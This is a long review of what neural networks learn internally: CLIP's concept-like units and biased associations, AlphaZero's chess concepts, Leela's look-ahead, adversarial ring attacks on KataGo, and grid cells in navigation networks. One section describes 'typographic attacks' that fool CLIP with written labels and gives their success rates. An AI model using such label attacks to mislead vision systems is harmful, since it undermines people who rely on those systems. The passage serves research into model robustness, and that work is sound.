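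Like CLIP's units, the human cells also respond to related things. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* reports that a cell that responded to Jennifer Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in "Friends". Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not claim that each cell stands for one person. They could show a patient only about 90 pictures in a session, and finding one that activated a cell among so few suggests that others would too. The researchers who studied CLIP could test a unit on millions of pictures.

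CLIP's units resemble human concept cells less closely in function. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, argue that these cells help store personal experiences by linking things a person has encountered together. One cell responded to Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren but not to Sylvester Stallone, although all three acted in *Rocky* films. Human cells can also form new associations quickly, whereas CLIP's weights stay fixed after training. Goh and colleagues warn that calling CLIP's units "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into them. They prefer to think of each unit as the visual version of a topic.

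Brain scans give the comparison only limited support. *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues, 2022) used scans of five people looking at 50 pictures to check whether pictures that produced similar activity in the hippocampus also had similar vectors in various networks. As a group, networks trained on pictures with text or sound matched the brain activity better than networks trained on pictures or text alone. But CLIP by itself did not match it significantly better than a comparable network trained only on pictures.

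### Fooling CLIP with a written label

If a written name activates the same units as the thing it names, a label on an object might change what CLIP recognises. Goh and colleagues stuck handwritten labels on common objects such as an apple, and the labels often changed the network's answer. They call this a *typographic attack*.

To measure how often this works, they printed a text eight times on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always in the same places. A probe on CLIP's activations then named the photographs. It had been right on 74.2 per cent of them without the text. On a photograph of a chihuahua, the word "pizza" reduced the probability of "Chihuahua" from 17.5 to 1.5 per cent and gave "pizza" 83.7 per cent. An attack counted as successful if the probe's top answer changed to the intended class. Success rates for four of the attacks were:

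| Text added | Intended answer | Success, % |
|---|---|---|
| trash | Waste container | 95.4 |
| shark | Great white shark | 62.2 |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5 |
| $$$ | Piggy bank | 36.4 |

The best attack succeeded 97 per cent of the time and changed only about 7 per cent of the pixels. These rates do not apply to words in general, because the researchers had searched for texts that worked well, both by trying short ImageNet class names and by looking for units that respond to particular texts. One unit responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", which helped to predict a failure that an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed. Researchers could test the unit's role directly by setting it to zero and checking whether CLIP still labelled dogs as piggy banks when "$$$" was added to the picture.

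A handwritten word on a piece of paper can fool CLIP, whereas earlier ways of fooling image networks usually required a computer to calculate a pattern. Goh and colleagues compare this to the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, such as "green" printed in red. Unlike people, CLIP cannot slow down to avoid mistakes, and it made many errors on the same task.

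### Harmful associations

Other units link groups of people with things that harm their reputation. One responds to images of the words "terrorism", "attack" and "horror", and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". To check whether the link was limited to this unit, Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's activations for images of different words, after subtracting the average over 10,000 English words. "Terrorist" had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with "Muslims", the highest for any word that did not contain "terror". The subtraction is needed because CLIP's activations are similar for all images of black text on a white background. Without it, "terrorism" and "Muslim" score about 0.98.

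A unit for illegal immigration responds to Latin American countries. OpenAI also reported a unit that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Similar associations affect how CLIP matches captions about emotions. For example, a unit for Asian culture contributes to matching the phrase "I feel pressured".

A unit for a sensitive topic does not prove that a network will treat people unfairly. Goh and colleagues suggest that a unit for hateful content might help to match a hateful picture with a caption that refutes it. Radford and colleagues tested CLIP's answers by asking it to classify 10,000 photographs of faces, with insulting labels among the options. It put 4.9 per cent of all the faces in non-human categories such as "gorilla". The rate was about 14 per cent for black people and under 8 per cent for every other group. It also put 16.5 per cent of men and 9.8 per cent of women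 in categories related to crime. These errors fit the associations in the units, but neither paper shows that the units caused them.

### How soon after release

OpenAI released CLIP on 5 January 2021, according to Brems's *A Beginner's Guide to the CLIP Model*, and Goh and colleagues published their article on 4 March. OpenAI's release announcement, *CLIP*, had already reported some of the findings, including that the network could read text in pictures. It also reported that CLIP had put about 32 per cent of pictures of people aged 20 or under into offensive categories, and that adding "child" as an option reduced this to about 9 per cent.

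The 58 days are the time to publication, and the discoveries may have come earlier. Goh was also an author of the CLIP paper. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he suggested the typographic attacks. Outsiders had taken more than two years to report gender stereotypes in word2vec, but the CLIP researchers had access to the network before its release, had tools for inspecting units, and knew from earlier work on word vectors what kinds of bias to look for.

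### Later evidence

Later research suggests that many of CLIP's units have narrow effects. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* traces how each unit influences the output through later attention heads, and reports that this influence is significant for fewer than 2 per cent of images. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) describes work that found features for abstract concepts such as death and music, whose pictures do not look alike.

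A network can also have units that link pictures to words without being trained on the two together. In *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. Other researchers had connected it to an image network trained without any text. They trained only a single layer of weights between the two on captioned pictures, which allowed GPT-J to write captions.

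The translation from pictures to words seemed to happen inside GPT-J rather than in that layer. Schwettmann and colleagues looked up the words closest to the layer's outputs and found that they matched the pictures no better than words chosen using random vectors. They then scored each of GPT-J's units by multiplying its activation by the effect of a small change in that activation on a word in the caption. One high-scoring unit responded to the parts of pictures that showed horses, and its outgoing weights favoured words such as "horses" and "ponies".

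Switching off the 6,400 highest-scoring units, about 1.4 per cent of those in the model, reduced the probability of the chosen word by 80 per cent on average, while switching off 6,400 random units had little effect. The team had picked the high-scoring units by their estimated effect on that word, so some drop was to be expected. About half of these units failed the team's interpretability test. Still, the units had formed during training on text alone, and the connecting layer only had to learn how to activate them.

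Schwettmann and colleagues note that several other systems connect a language model to an image network trained with text, such as CLIP. These systems could inherit CLIP's weakness to written labels, but the success rates from 2021 do not show how often such labels would mislead them. When CLIP has to choose between "apple" and "iPod", it cannot answer that the picture shows an apple with "iPod" written on it. A model that writes its own answers can give that description, so measuring its weakness requires separate tests.

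## Human and unfamiliar concepts in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

CLIP learned from human-made pictures and captions, so human concepts could have reached it through the data. A program that learns a game by playing against itself has no human examples to copy, so any human concept researchers find inside it probably formed because it helps the program win. The program may also learn things that no human player knows.

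### TD-Gammon's opening plays

In the early 1990s, a program called TD-Gammon changed how experts open a game of backgammon. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes how its network learned to estimate the likely result from the position of the pieces, called checkers. To choose a move, the program estimates the result after every legal move and picks the best. In training it plays both sides, starting from random weights. After each move, it changes every weight by

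α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σ λ^(t−k) gₖ

Here Yₜ is the estimate at move t, and gₖ is the effect of a small change in the weight on the estimate at move k. The sum runs over all moves up to t, and the small constant α sets the size of each weight change. If the estimate rises from one move to the next, the formula raises the estimates for earlier positions too. With λ at 0.5, each move counts half as much as the one after it. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the newest estimate.

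Tesauro's first backgammon networks received only the number of checkers at each location. Within a few thousand games, they learned to hit opposing checkers and to avoid leaving their own exposed. These early strategies treated each feature of the board as having a fixed value. Later, the networks learned that the value of holding a location depends on where the other checkers are. After 200,000 games, a network with 40 hidden units played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games. The weights into its hidden units formed patterns that roughly matched features a programmer might have designed.

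For 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by moving one checker from the sixth point to the fifth. This risks losing ground if the opponent hits the checker, but builds a strong position if the opponent misses. TD-Gammon rated separating the two rearmost checkers higher. In 1992 the former world champion Bill Robertie published an analysis in which the program played out both choices many times, and separating the checkers gave better results. A few top players tried the new play and won tournaments, and by 1995 the old one had almost disappeared from competition.

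The version of TD-Gammon that changed expert practice was not entirely self-taught, because Tesauro had added hand-made features to its inputs. Its success may also owe less to the learning formula than it seems to. In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair produced a competitive backgammon network without back-propagation or Tesauro's formula. They used simple hill-climbing, which tries changes to the weights and keeps those that help.

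### Three programs, with and without human games

Google's DeepMind later built three programs that combine neural networks with search. AlphaGo, which beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go in March 2016, first learned to predict moves from human games and then improved by playing against versions of itself. AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, started with random weights and learned only from self-play. AlphaZero used the same approach for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

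*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains how AlphaGo Zero's network and search share the work. For any position, the network produces a probability P for each legal move and an estimate of the chance of winning. The search then explores possible continuations. At each position it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average estimate from the continuations of this move explored so far, n is the number of times the search has tried the move, N is the total for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. Suppose N is 900 and c is 1. A move with a P of 0.3 that the search has tried 299 times gets a bonus of 0.03, while an untried move with a P of 0.0001 gets 0.003. The network steers the search towards moves it rates as likely, but the search can still choose an unlikely move if the few continuations explored turn out very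 well.

In training, the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win. It gradually learns to reproduce what the search finds by calculation. A surprising move by one of these programs may therefore come from the network itself or from the search choosing a move that the network had not ranked first.

### Move 37

AlphaGo won its second game against Lee. Its move 37 in that game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally above an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver of DeepMind recalls that players learn to play this move only on the third or fourth line. Some thought the operator had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot told Dharna and colleagues that he and his coworkers, watching in DeepMind's London office, spent an hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's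 plan.

In a statement after the match, reproduced on the website History of Information, Google put the chance that a human would play move 37 at 1 in 10,000. It gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only one AlphaGo lost. The figure measures how rare a move would be among human players, not how good it is.

AlphaGo did not copy move 37 from its human examples. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that AlphaGo must have learned the value of such moves in self-play, and that another training run might never have explored them. This is plausible, but we cannot tell from one move how much came from learned judgement and how much from calculation during the game, or whether AlphaGo had learned a general idea that it would apply elsewhere.

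### Corner sequences and ladders

AlphaGo Zero gives better evidence of general knowledge because it learned without human games. Over many centuries, Go players have developed standard corner sequences called joseki. Silver recalls that during 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero discovered all the joseki that people played. It later dropped some for its own variations, which professionals now study. Silver's "all" may be imprecise, but even a partial match suggests that many joseki follow from the game itself and not just from tradition.

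AlphaGo Zero learned things in a less human order. In a *ladder*, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, leaving it a single escape at each step. A stone on the far side of the board can decide whether the chase succeeds. Beginners learn ladders early, but DeepMind reported in 2017 that AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, a later program that learned in a similar way, often mishandled ladders. One likely reason is that a person can follow a ladder with a simple rule, while a convolutional network passes information only a short distance at each layer.

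### Probing AlphaZero for chess concepts

Chess is convenient for a systematic search, because programmers had already written many human concepts into older chess programs as formulas. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, used these formulas to study AlphaZero's network without its search. They proceeded as follows:

1. Define each concept as a function that gives a number for any position. For example, the function for "bishop pair" gives 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many functions, such as those for king safety and mobility, came from the chess program Stockfish 8. The team wrote another 116, including forks and pins.
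2. Calculate the concept's value for up to 100,000 positions from human games, and for separate positions kept for testing.
3. Run the positions through a saved copy of AlphaZero's network and record the 16,384 activations after one of its 20 layers.
4. Train a linear probe to predict the concept's value from those activations. As in the sentiment study, an L1 penalty makes the probe rely on few of them.
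5. Repeat this for every concept, every layer and many copies saved during a million training steps.

For concepts with a range of values, they scored each probe by

r² = 1 − Σ(c − g)² / Σ(c − m)²

where c is the true value for a test position, g is the probe's prediction, m is the average value, and the sums run over all the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts, 90 per cent accuracy gives a score of 0.8 and guessing gives 0.

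One control used probes on the raw board to measure how much of each concept was readable before any processing by the network. The other used probes trained to predict random numbers to check that a good score reflected the concept and not just the flexibility of a probe with thousands of inputs.

### What appeared, and when

Probes began to detect many concepts at about 32,000 training steps, early in the run. Stockfish's overall score for a position is one of the most complex concepts, since it combines all the others. From 64,000 steps onwards, probes at the tenth layer predicted it with an r² above 0.75. A second training run gave very similar results.

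Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became steadily more accurate through the network's layers, so the network seems to compute at least one move ahead. Probes for some other concepts, such as threats in general, were most accurate at an early layer and much less accurate later. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network uses such concepts as intermediate steps and then discards them or stores them in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probes could barely detect a few concepts, mostly about pawns, at any layer.

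In the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore the threatened capture because its search always plays out such exchanges first. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the coming capture.

The team tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of a game's result from the concepts' values, to see which concepts mattered to the estimate. Material became important first, between about 10,000 and 30,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed from 32,000 steps. The relative values of the pieces approached those in chess textbooks after 128,000 steps.

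Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and member of the team, assessed the same period without seeing these measurements. He studied samples of 100 games between successive versions. He thought the version at 16,000 steps misjudged material, the one at 32,000 had largely mastered it, and the main advance by 64,000 was in king safety. His assessment agreed with the probe results, which matters because he judged only the moves, while the probes used only the activations.

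### AlphaZero's openings and human history

AlphaZero's first moves became less varied as it trained, the opposite of the trend in human chess. McGrath and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely players spread their choices among White's 20 possible first moves. An even spread over all 20 has an entropy of 4.32 bits. In recorded human games from before 1800, the entropy was only 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone moved the king's pawn two squares. By the end of the twentieth century it had risen to 1.87 bits, equivalent to an even choice among about four moves. AlphaZero began with an even spread over all 20 moves and narrowed to between 2.76 and 3.02 bits, equivalent to about seven or eight moves. Random choices that the designers added to self-play account for part of that remaining variety.

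Chance also affected which openings AlphaZero preferred. In the Ruy Lopez opening, Black can respond with a pawn move or with the Berlin defence, which players long considered slightly inferior until Kramnik championed it. In two of four training runs, AlphaZero gave the Berlin defence a probability of about 90 per cent. In the other two, it gave the Berlin defence less than 8 per cent and preferred the pawn move. Chess theory rates the two replies as about equal, so each run settled on a good one.

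### What a probe cannot prove

A high score shows that a concept can be predicted from the activations, but the network may represent something else that usually accompanies it. Testing on held-out positions does not rule this out, because the two may occur together there as well. It is seldom possible in chess to separate them by changing only the concept. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a queen that cannot move without exposing its king to check. Moving the queen out of danger changes at least two concepts.

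People had also chosen the concepts that the probes tested for and played the games in the probes' data. Verschure's objection to NETtalk is weaker here because AlphaZero was trained on neither the concepts nor the games. But searching for human concepts in human games cannot reveal anything AlphaZero learned that people do not know, and it may miss cases where the network's version of a concept differs from the human one.

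Later work shows why that difference matters. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) studies a transformer that plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search. It plays closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) notes that researchers have also read Go terms from the activations of Go networks, but warns that this does not show that a model can apply a concept when choosing a move.

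### Teaching unfamiliar concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They could not start from a list of named concepts, so they used AlphaZero's search to guide them. From a given position, the search produces one preferred line of play and several rejected ones. The team ran the positions along each line through the network and looked for a direction along which the activations score higher for the preferred line than for the rejected ones at every step. Many directions may meet this condition, so they used an L1 penalty to choose one with few large components.

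The researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero from late in training disagreed about the best move, since such positions are likely to involve advanced knowledge. This produced many candidate concepts, which then had to pass two tests.

The first test was whether a concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version on less than 20 per cent of the concept's positions. The team trained the earlier version on some of those positions and tested it on others. They kept a concept if this training helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 per cent of the candidate concepts.

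The second test was for novelty. The team collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and checked which set better reconstructed each concept's direction. They dropped the 27.1 per cent of remaining concepts that AlphaZero's games did not consistently reconstruct better. Fewer than 2 per cent of the original candidates passed both tests. A concept that passed the second test is more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, but some human players may still know it.

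Four grandmasters then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as right if it matched AlphaZero's move:

| Grandmaster | Before, % right | After, % right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 |
| 2 | 33 | 58 |
| 3 | 25 | 42 |
| 4 | 38 | 44 |

Together they went from 13 right answers out of 52 to 24 out of 52. All four improved, though one did so by only a single puzzle. They cannot have memorised the answers, because the final puzzles were new. But the puzzles varied in difficulty, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's solutions, so some of the gain may have come from easier puzzles or from practice alone.

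One concept involved improving one's own pieces while restricting the opponent's. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop to the square where most players would have put it at once. The pawn move weakens the black king's position just enough that White can sacrifice the queen several moves later and still have the advantage. Schut and colleagues concede that provoking a pawn with a bishop is an old idea, but think the planned sacrifice may be new. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before seeing the solutions and two of four afterwards.

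Another concept, which involves gaining space instead of winning back lost material, was harder to teach. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle at the start of the study but missed it in another at the end. Schut and colleagues suggest that rules of thumb AlphaZero never learned, such as bringing the king to safety early, limit which ideas human players consider.

### Look-ahead without search

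McGrath and colleagues found signs that AlphaZero's network looks one move ahead. Stronger evidence comes from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. Its network is now a transformer that keeps a separate vector for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test what information it stores for each square.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) turned off the search and studied how the network alone solves puzzles. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a smaller version of it does not. In each, the player makes a move, the opponent replies, and the player makes a second move.

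Their main method, *activation patching*, starts with a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that greatly affects the network's choice of move. The researchers run the network on both positions, then rerun it on the original with one square's activations replaced by those from the changed position. If the right move becomes much less likely, that square's activations held information the network needed.

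In the middle layers, one of the most important squares was the one where the player's *second* move would land. Replacing that square's activations in the tenth layer was equivalent, on average, to lowering the probability of the right first move from 50 to 13 per cent. For the most important of the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the average effect was equivalent to a drop from 50 to 37 per cent.

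The team also found an attention head that often carries information from the second move's square back to the first's. In over 10 per cent of puzzles, setting one of its attention values to zero, out of about 1.5 million in the network, had an effect at least as large as a drop from 50 to 18 per cent. Unlike McGrath's probes, these interventions show that the network uses the information. A probe could also read the player's second move from the activations with 92 per cent accuracy. But the researchers picked puzzles where look-ahead was especially likely, and they do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position.

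Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of moves still further ahead, up to the player's fourth move, though probes decoded that move with low accuracy. The network also seems to compare alternative lines of play. When Cruz disrupted the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another. It relied on future moves much more in some types of position than in others.

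A network can also find the right move in an earlier layer but not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied Leela's final output stage to the activations of earlier layers to see which move the network would have chosen at each layer. They identified 8,648 puzzles where an earlier layer had the solution but the final output was a different move. Jenner's tests gave similar results on these puzzles, so look-ahead was still working. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, while the final output was usually a quiet move. When the researchers adjusted the activations to favour safe play less, the network solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

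### Ring-shaped groups that KataGo misjudges

A network can play far better than any amateur and still lack a concept that amateurs learn easily. KataGo is a leading open-source Go program, trained by self-play much as AlphaZero was. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo. The opponent places a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround the group with a ring, then captures the ring by surrounding it from outside. According to the forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent until a move or two before it loses the stones.

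More search does not reliably stop the attack, which can succeed even when KataGo explores 10 million steps per move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method and beat several top programs without a computer's help. The website *Adversarial policies in Go* lists five other programs with the same weakness, including ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero.

These programs evidently learned a way of judging whether stones are safe that works in ordinary games but fails for rings of stones. A researcher who trained a probe on ordinary games might well conclude that KataGo has the human concept of a safe group, because rings are so rare in those games.

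KataGo's developers have fixed the original attack. In December 2022 they began starting a small share of self-play games from positions with rings, and KataGo stopped losing to the first opponent. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that opponents with further training could beat the improved versions:

| KataGo version | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins, % |
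|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97 |
| May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47 |
| December 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| May 2024 | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56 |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Additional search helps much more against this attack than against rings. KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training in February 2024.

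Tseng and colleagues tried two defences of their own. They trained KataGo in nine rounds, against newer attackers each time. The final version beat the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing power, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 search steps. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, to test whether convolution caused the weakness, and ring attacks beat that too. The 2025 study of life-and-death problems still lists KataGo's vulnerability to such attacks among the known flaws of self-taught programs.

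Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes programs to misjudge rings. A program that plays only copies of itself seldom sees rings, and its opponent misjudges them in the same way, so nothing corrects the error. Tesauro described this danger in 1995. He warned that in a game without chance, self-play might explore only a narrow range of positions and produce a terrible strategy that still works when the program plays itself. In backgammon, the dice force a program to explore many kinds of position.

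## Grid cells in navigation networks and the role of the modeller's choices

In 2018 two teams reported that networks trained to track a moving animal's position had learned units resembling grid cells, neurons that help mammals navigate. As with the chess concepts in AlphaZero, the structure matched something people already knew from outside the network. Other researchers then argued that the modellers had in effect built in the grids through the way they set up the training.

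### Grid cells and path integration

A grid cell fires whenever an animal stands at a corner of an imaginary lattice of equilateral triangles that covers the floor. Neuroscientists described these cells in 2005. They are found in a part of the brain called the entorhinal cortex, in groups called modules. The lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation but are shifted relative to one another, and the spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next. The neighbouring hippocampus contains place cells, which fire when the animal is at one or several separate spots.

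*Path integration* means working out one's position by adding up one's movements. An animal that walks three metres east and four metres north can know, without any landmark, that it is five metres from where it started. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) reviews the evidence that grid cells are used for path integration, including experiments in which disrupting these cells made animals worse at it.

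A repeating pattern lets a network distinguish more positions than it has cells, using the same update rule everywhere. In a corridor with twelve positions, for example, one module could have three cells that fire in turn as the animal moves along, and another could have four. At position 7, the first module is at 1 (the remainder after dividing 7 by 3) and the second is at 3 (the remainder after dividing 7 by 4). One step forward moves each module on by one, to 2 and 0, which is the code for position 8. Together, the seven cells give each of the twelve positions a different code.

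### The two results of 2018

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units. At each step, the network received a simulated animal's speed and direction and had to output the animal's x and y coordinates. They then mapped each unit's average activity across the arena. Some maps showed regularly spaced patches, while others showed bands or activity along one wall.

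The shape of the grids depended on the shape of the arena. Square arenas tended to produce rectangular grids, whereas rats' grid cells usually keep their triangular lattice even in a square enclosure. The grids appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise to the units, set the speed to zero for much of the time and penalised high activations to represent the energy that brain cells use. Cueva and Wei identified the grid-like units by looking at the maps and did not use a numerical score, so there is no pass rate to compare with later results.

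In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained an LSTM network at DeepMind. Its inputs were also speed and turning, but instead of coordinates it had to output the activations of simulated place cells, each active around one spot, and of simulated cells that track which way the head points. A layer of 512 units sat between the LSTM and these outputs. At every training step, the program switched off a random half of these units, a technique called dropout.

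The team gave each of the 512 units a *grid score*. To compute it, they slid a copy of the unit's activity map over the original and recorded how well the two matched at each shift. If the activity forms a triangular lattice, the resulting pattern of matches looks the same when rotated by 60 or 120 degrees, but not by 30, 90 or 150. The score is high when the pattern matches itself much better at 60 and 120 degrees than at the other three angles. A unit counted as grid-like if it scored significantly higher than maps in which the team had shuffled the patches of activity.

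Of the 512 units, 129 (25.2 per cent) passed. Their grid spacings fell into three clusters, increasing by a factor of about 1.5 from one cluster to the next, much like the modules in rodents. The team retrained the network 100 times, and on average 23 per cent of units passed. Without dropout or a similar constraint, no grids formed.

Edvard Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering grid cells, says in The Scientist's *Artificial Intelligence Mimics Navigation Cells in the Brain* that the paper "came out of the blue". Banino and colleagues wrote that grid-like units emerge "in a generic network trained to path integrate", and the later dispute is largely about the word "generic".

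### A theory of where the triangles come from

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues at Stanford doubted that DeepMind's units were really grids. Their 2023 paper, *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, reported that the units scored no higher than blurred random noise. Blurring leaves patches of similar size at fairly even distances, and some of these form a rough triangular pattern by chance. The shuffled maps were evidently a weaker control.

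The group had already proposed a way to get clear triangular lattices, in Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*. The explanation concerns the step from the hidden units to the simulated place cells:

1. Give each simulated place cell a *surround*, so that its target activation is high at the centre and slightly negative in a ring around it.
2. Targets of this shape vary most strongly at one particular wavelength across the floor. The hidden units can best reproduce them with waves of that length, running in any direction.
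3. Forbid negative activations in the hidden units. Two waves that cross at right angles add up to a square pattern whose troughs are as deep as its peaks are high. Three waves at 60 degrees to one another can form a triangular lattice whose peaks are twice as high as its troughs are deep. The triangular lattice therefore conflicts least with the ban on negative values.

Sorscher and colleagues tested these conditions in three kinds of network. Broad targets with no surround gave square grids, like those of Cueva and Wei, and a surround alone gave irregular patterns. Combining a surround with the ban on negative values gave triangular lattices in all three networks. One of the three received place-cell activity as input and did no path integration, so the lattices do not require it.

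### Eleven thousand networks

In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) asked how often networks trained on path integration develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks, using four recurrent designs, four activation functions, three training procedures and five ways of encoding the target position. They also varied the dropout, the starting weights, the penalty on large weights, and the width and shape of place-cell-like targets.

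A network counted as having learned the task if its average position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit had a grid score above 0.8. According to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), nearly 90 per cent of the networks learned the task, but only about 10 per cent of those had such a unit.

The outcome depended mainly on the target:

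| What the network had to output | Lattices in the hidden units |
|---|---|
| x and y coordinates | No |
| Distance and angle | No |
| Place cells with a single bump of activity | No |
| A narrow bump minus a wide one of equal height | No |
| The same, with heights chosen to suit the theory | 1 run in 1,086 did as well as the next row |
| A narrow bump minus a wide one, each divided by its total | Yes, at some widths |
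| The same, with place cells of varied sizes and several bumps each | No |

Dividing each bump by its total changes the target considerably. The widths that worked best were 12 and 24 centimetres. If both bumps have a height of 1, they cancel at the centre and leave only a negative ring. Dividing by the totals makes the wide bump about a quarter as high as the narrow one, so if the narrow bump has a height of 1, the target is 0.75 at the centre and about −0.07 at a distance of 36 centimetres. Schaeffer and colleagues report that several earlier papers, including the 2019 theory paper, described bumps of equal height, while their code divided by the totals.

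The successful run among the 1,086 also depended on its random starting weights, because two other runs with identical settings but different starting weights produced poor grids. Even with the best targets, nearly every network developed grids of only one spacing, and the width of the target bumps determined that spacing. Because the modeller chooses the width, the spacing in these networks is not a prediction about the brain.

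The 10 per cent figure depends on which settings the researchers sampled, so it is not a general estimate of how often such networks develop grid cells. The researchers sampled mostly settings close to those that had produced grids before, and they counted a network as having grid cells if at least one unit scored highly. Both choices probably raised the rate. The comparison between targets is more informative because it shows which choice affects whether grid cells appear.

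### The reply and what followed

In a reply posted in November 2022, Sorscher, Ganguli and co-authors argued that their theory already explained the failures, because it predicts which targets should produce grids. They objected to the suggestion that earlier work had relied on undisclosed fine-tuning. They also reported that grids still formed when the width of the target bumps changed, and released code in which even single-bump targets produced lattices, though these were square.

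Their 2023 paper supports part of this defence. In a short summary on its first page, they describe both non-negative activations and targets with a surround as essential. But the first highlight mentions only path integration and non-negative activations, so someone skimming the paper could easily conclude that any sensible target would work.

Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, answered that their complaint had never been about fine-tuning as such. They objected to presenting grids as a natural result of path integration when they came from a target chosen to produce them. They also tested the reply's claims:

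- The square lattices from single-bump targets depended on heavy dropout, a high learning rate and a particular training procedure. Changing any of these made the lattices disappear, although the networks could still track position.
- The reply had varied the width of the target bumps only between 11 and 13 centimetres. Between 8 and 20 centimetres, the grids again proved sensitive to width, even in networks as large as those in the reply.
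- Forbidding negative activations increased the number of triangular lattices but also of square ones, which the theory does not predict.

By this stage the two groups agreed that the shape of the target matters a great deal. They still disagreed about how narrow a range of targets produces grid cells and whether it is fair to say that the cells "emerge" within that range. Schaeffer and colleagues have the better case on the original claim, because thousands of networks learned path integration without developing grid cells.

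Dorrell and Whittington, who have their own theory of grid cells, do not think the need for precise settings is fatal, since the brain could use those settings. They see a bigger problem in the targets, because real place cells fit a single bump better than the shape with a surround. They also point out that networks that only encode position can form triangular lattices, but the lattices point in different directions. Training the networks on path integration as well aligns the lattices, as in a real module.

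Other training methods avoid the disputed targets. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) requires a short step to change the network's activations by the same amount in every direction, and finds this requirement crucial for triangular grids in several types of network. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained several grid modules at once by training networks to path-integrate while keeping the codes for different positions well separated. Dorrell and Whittington conclude that networks reliably learn grids when they must path-integrate and encode position under biological constraints, chiefly low and non-negative activity. It is still unclear exactly which constraints are necessary.

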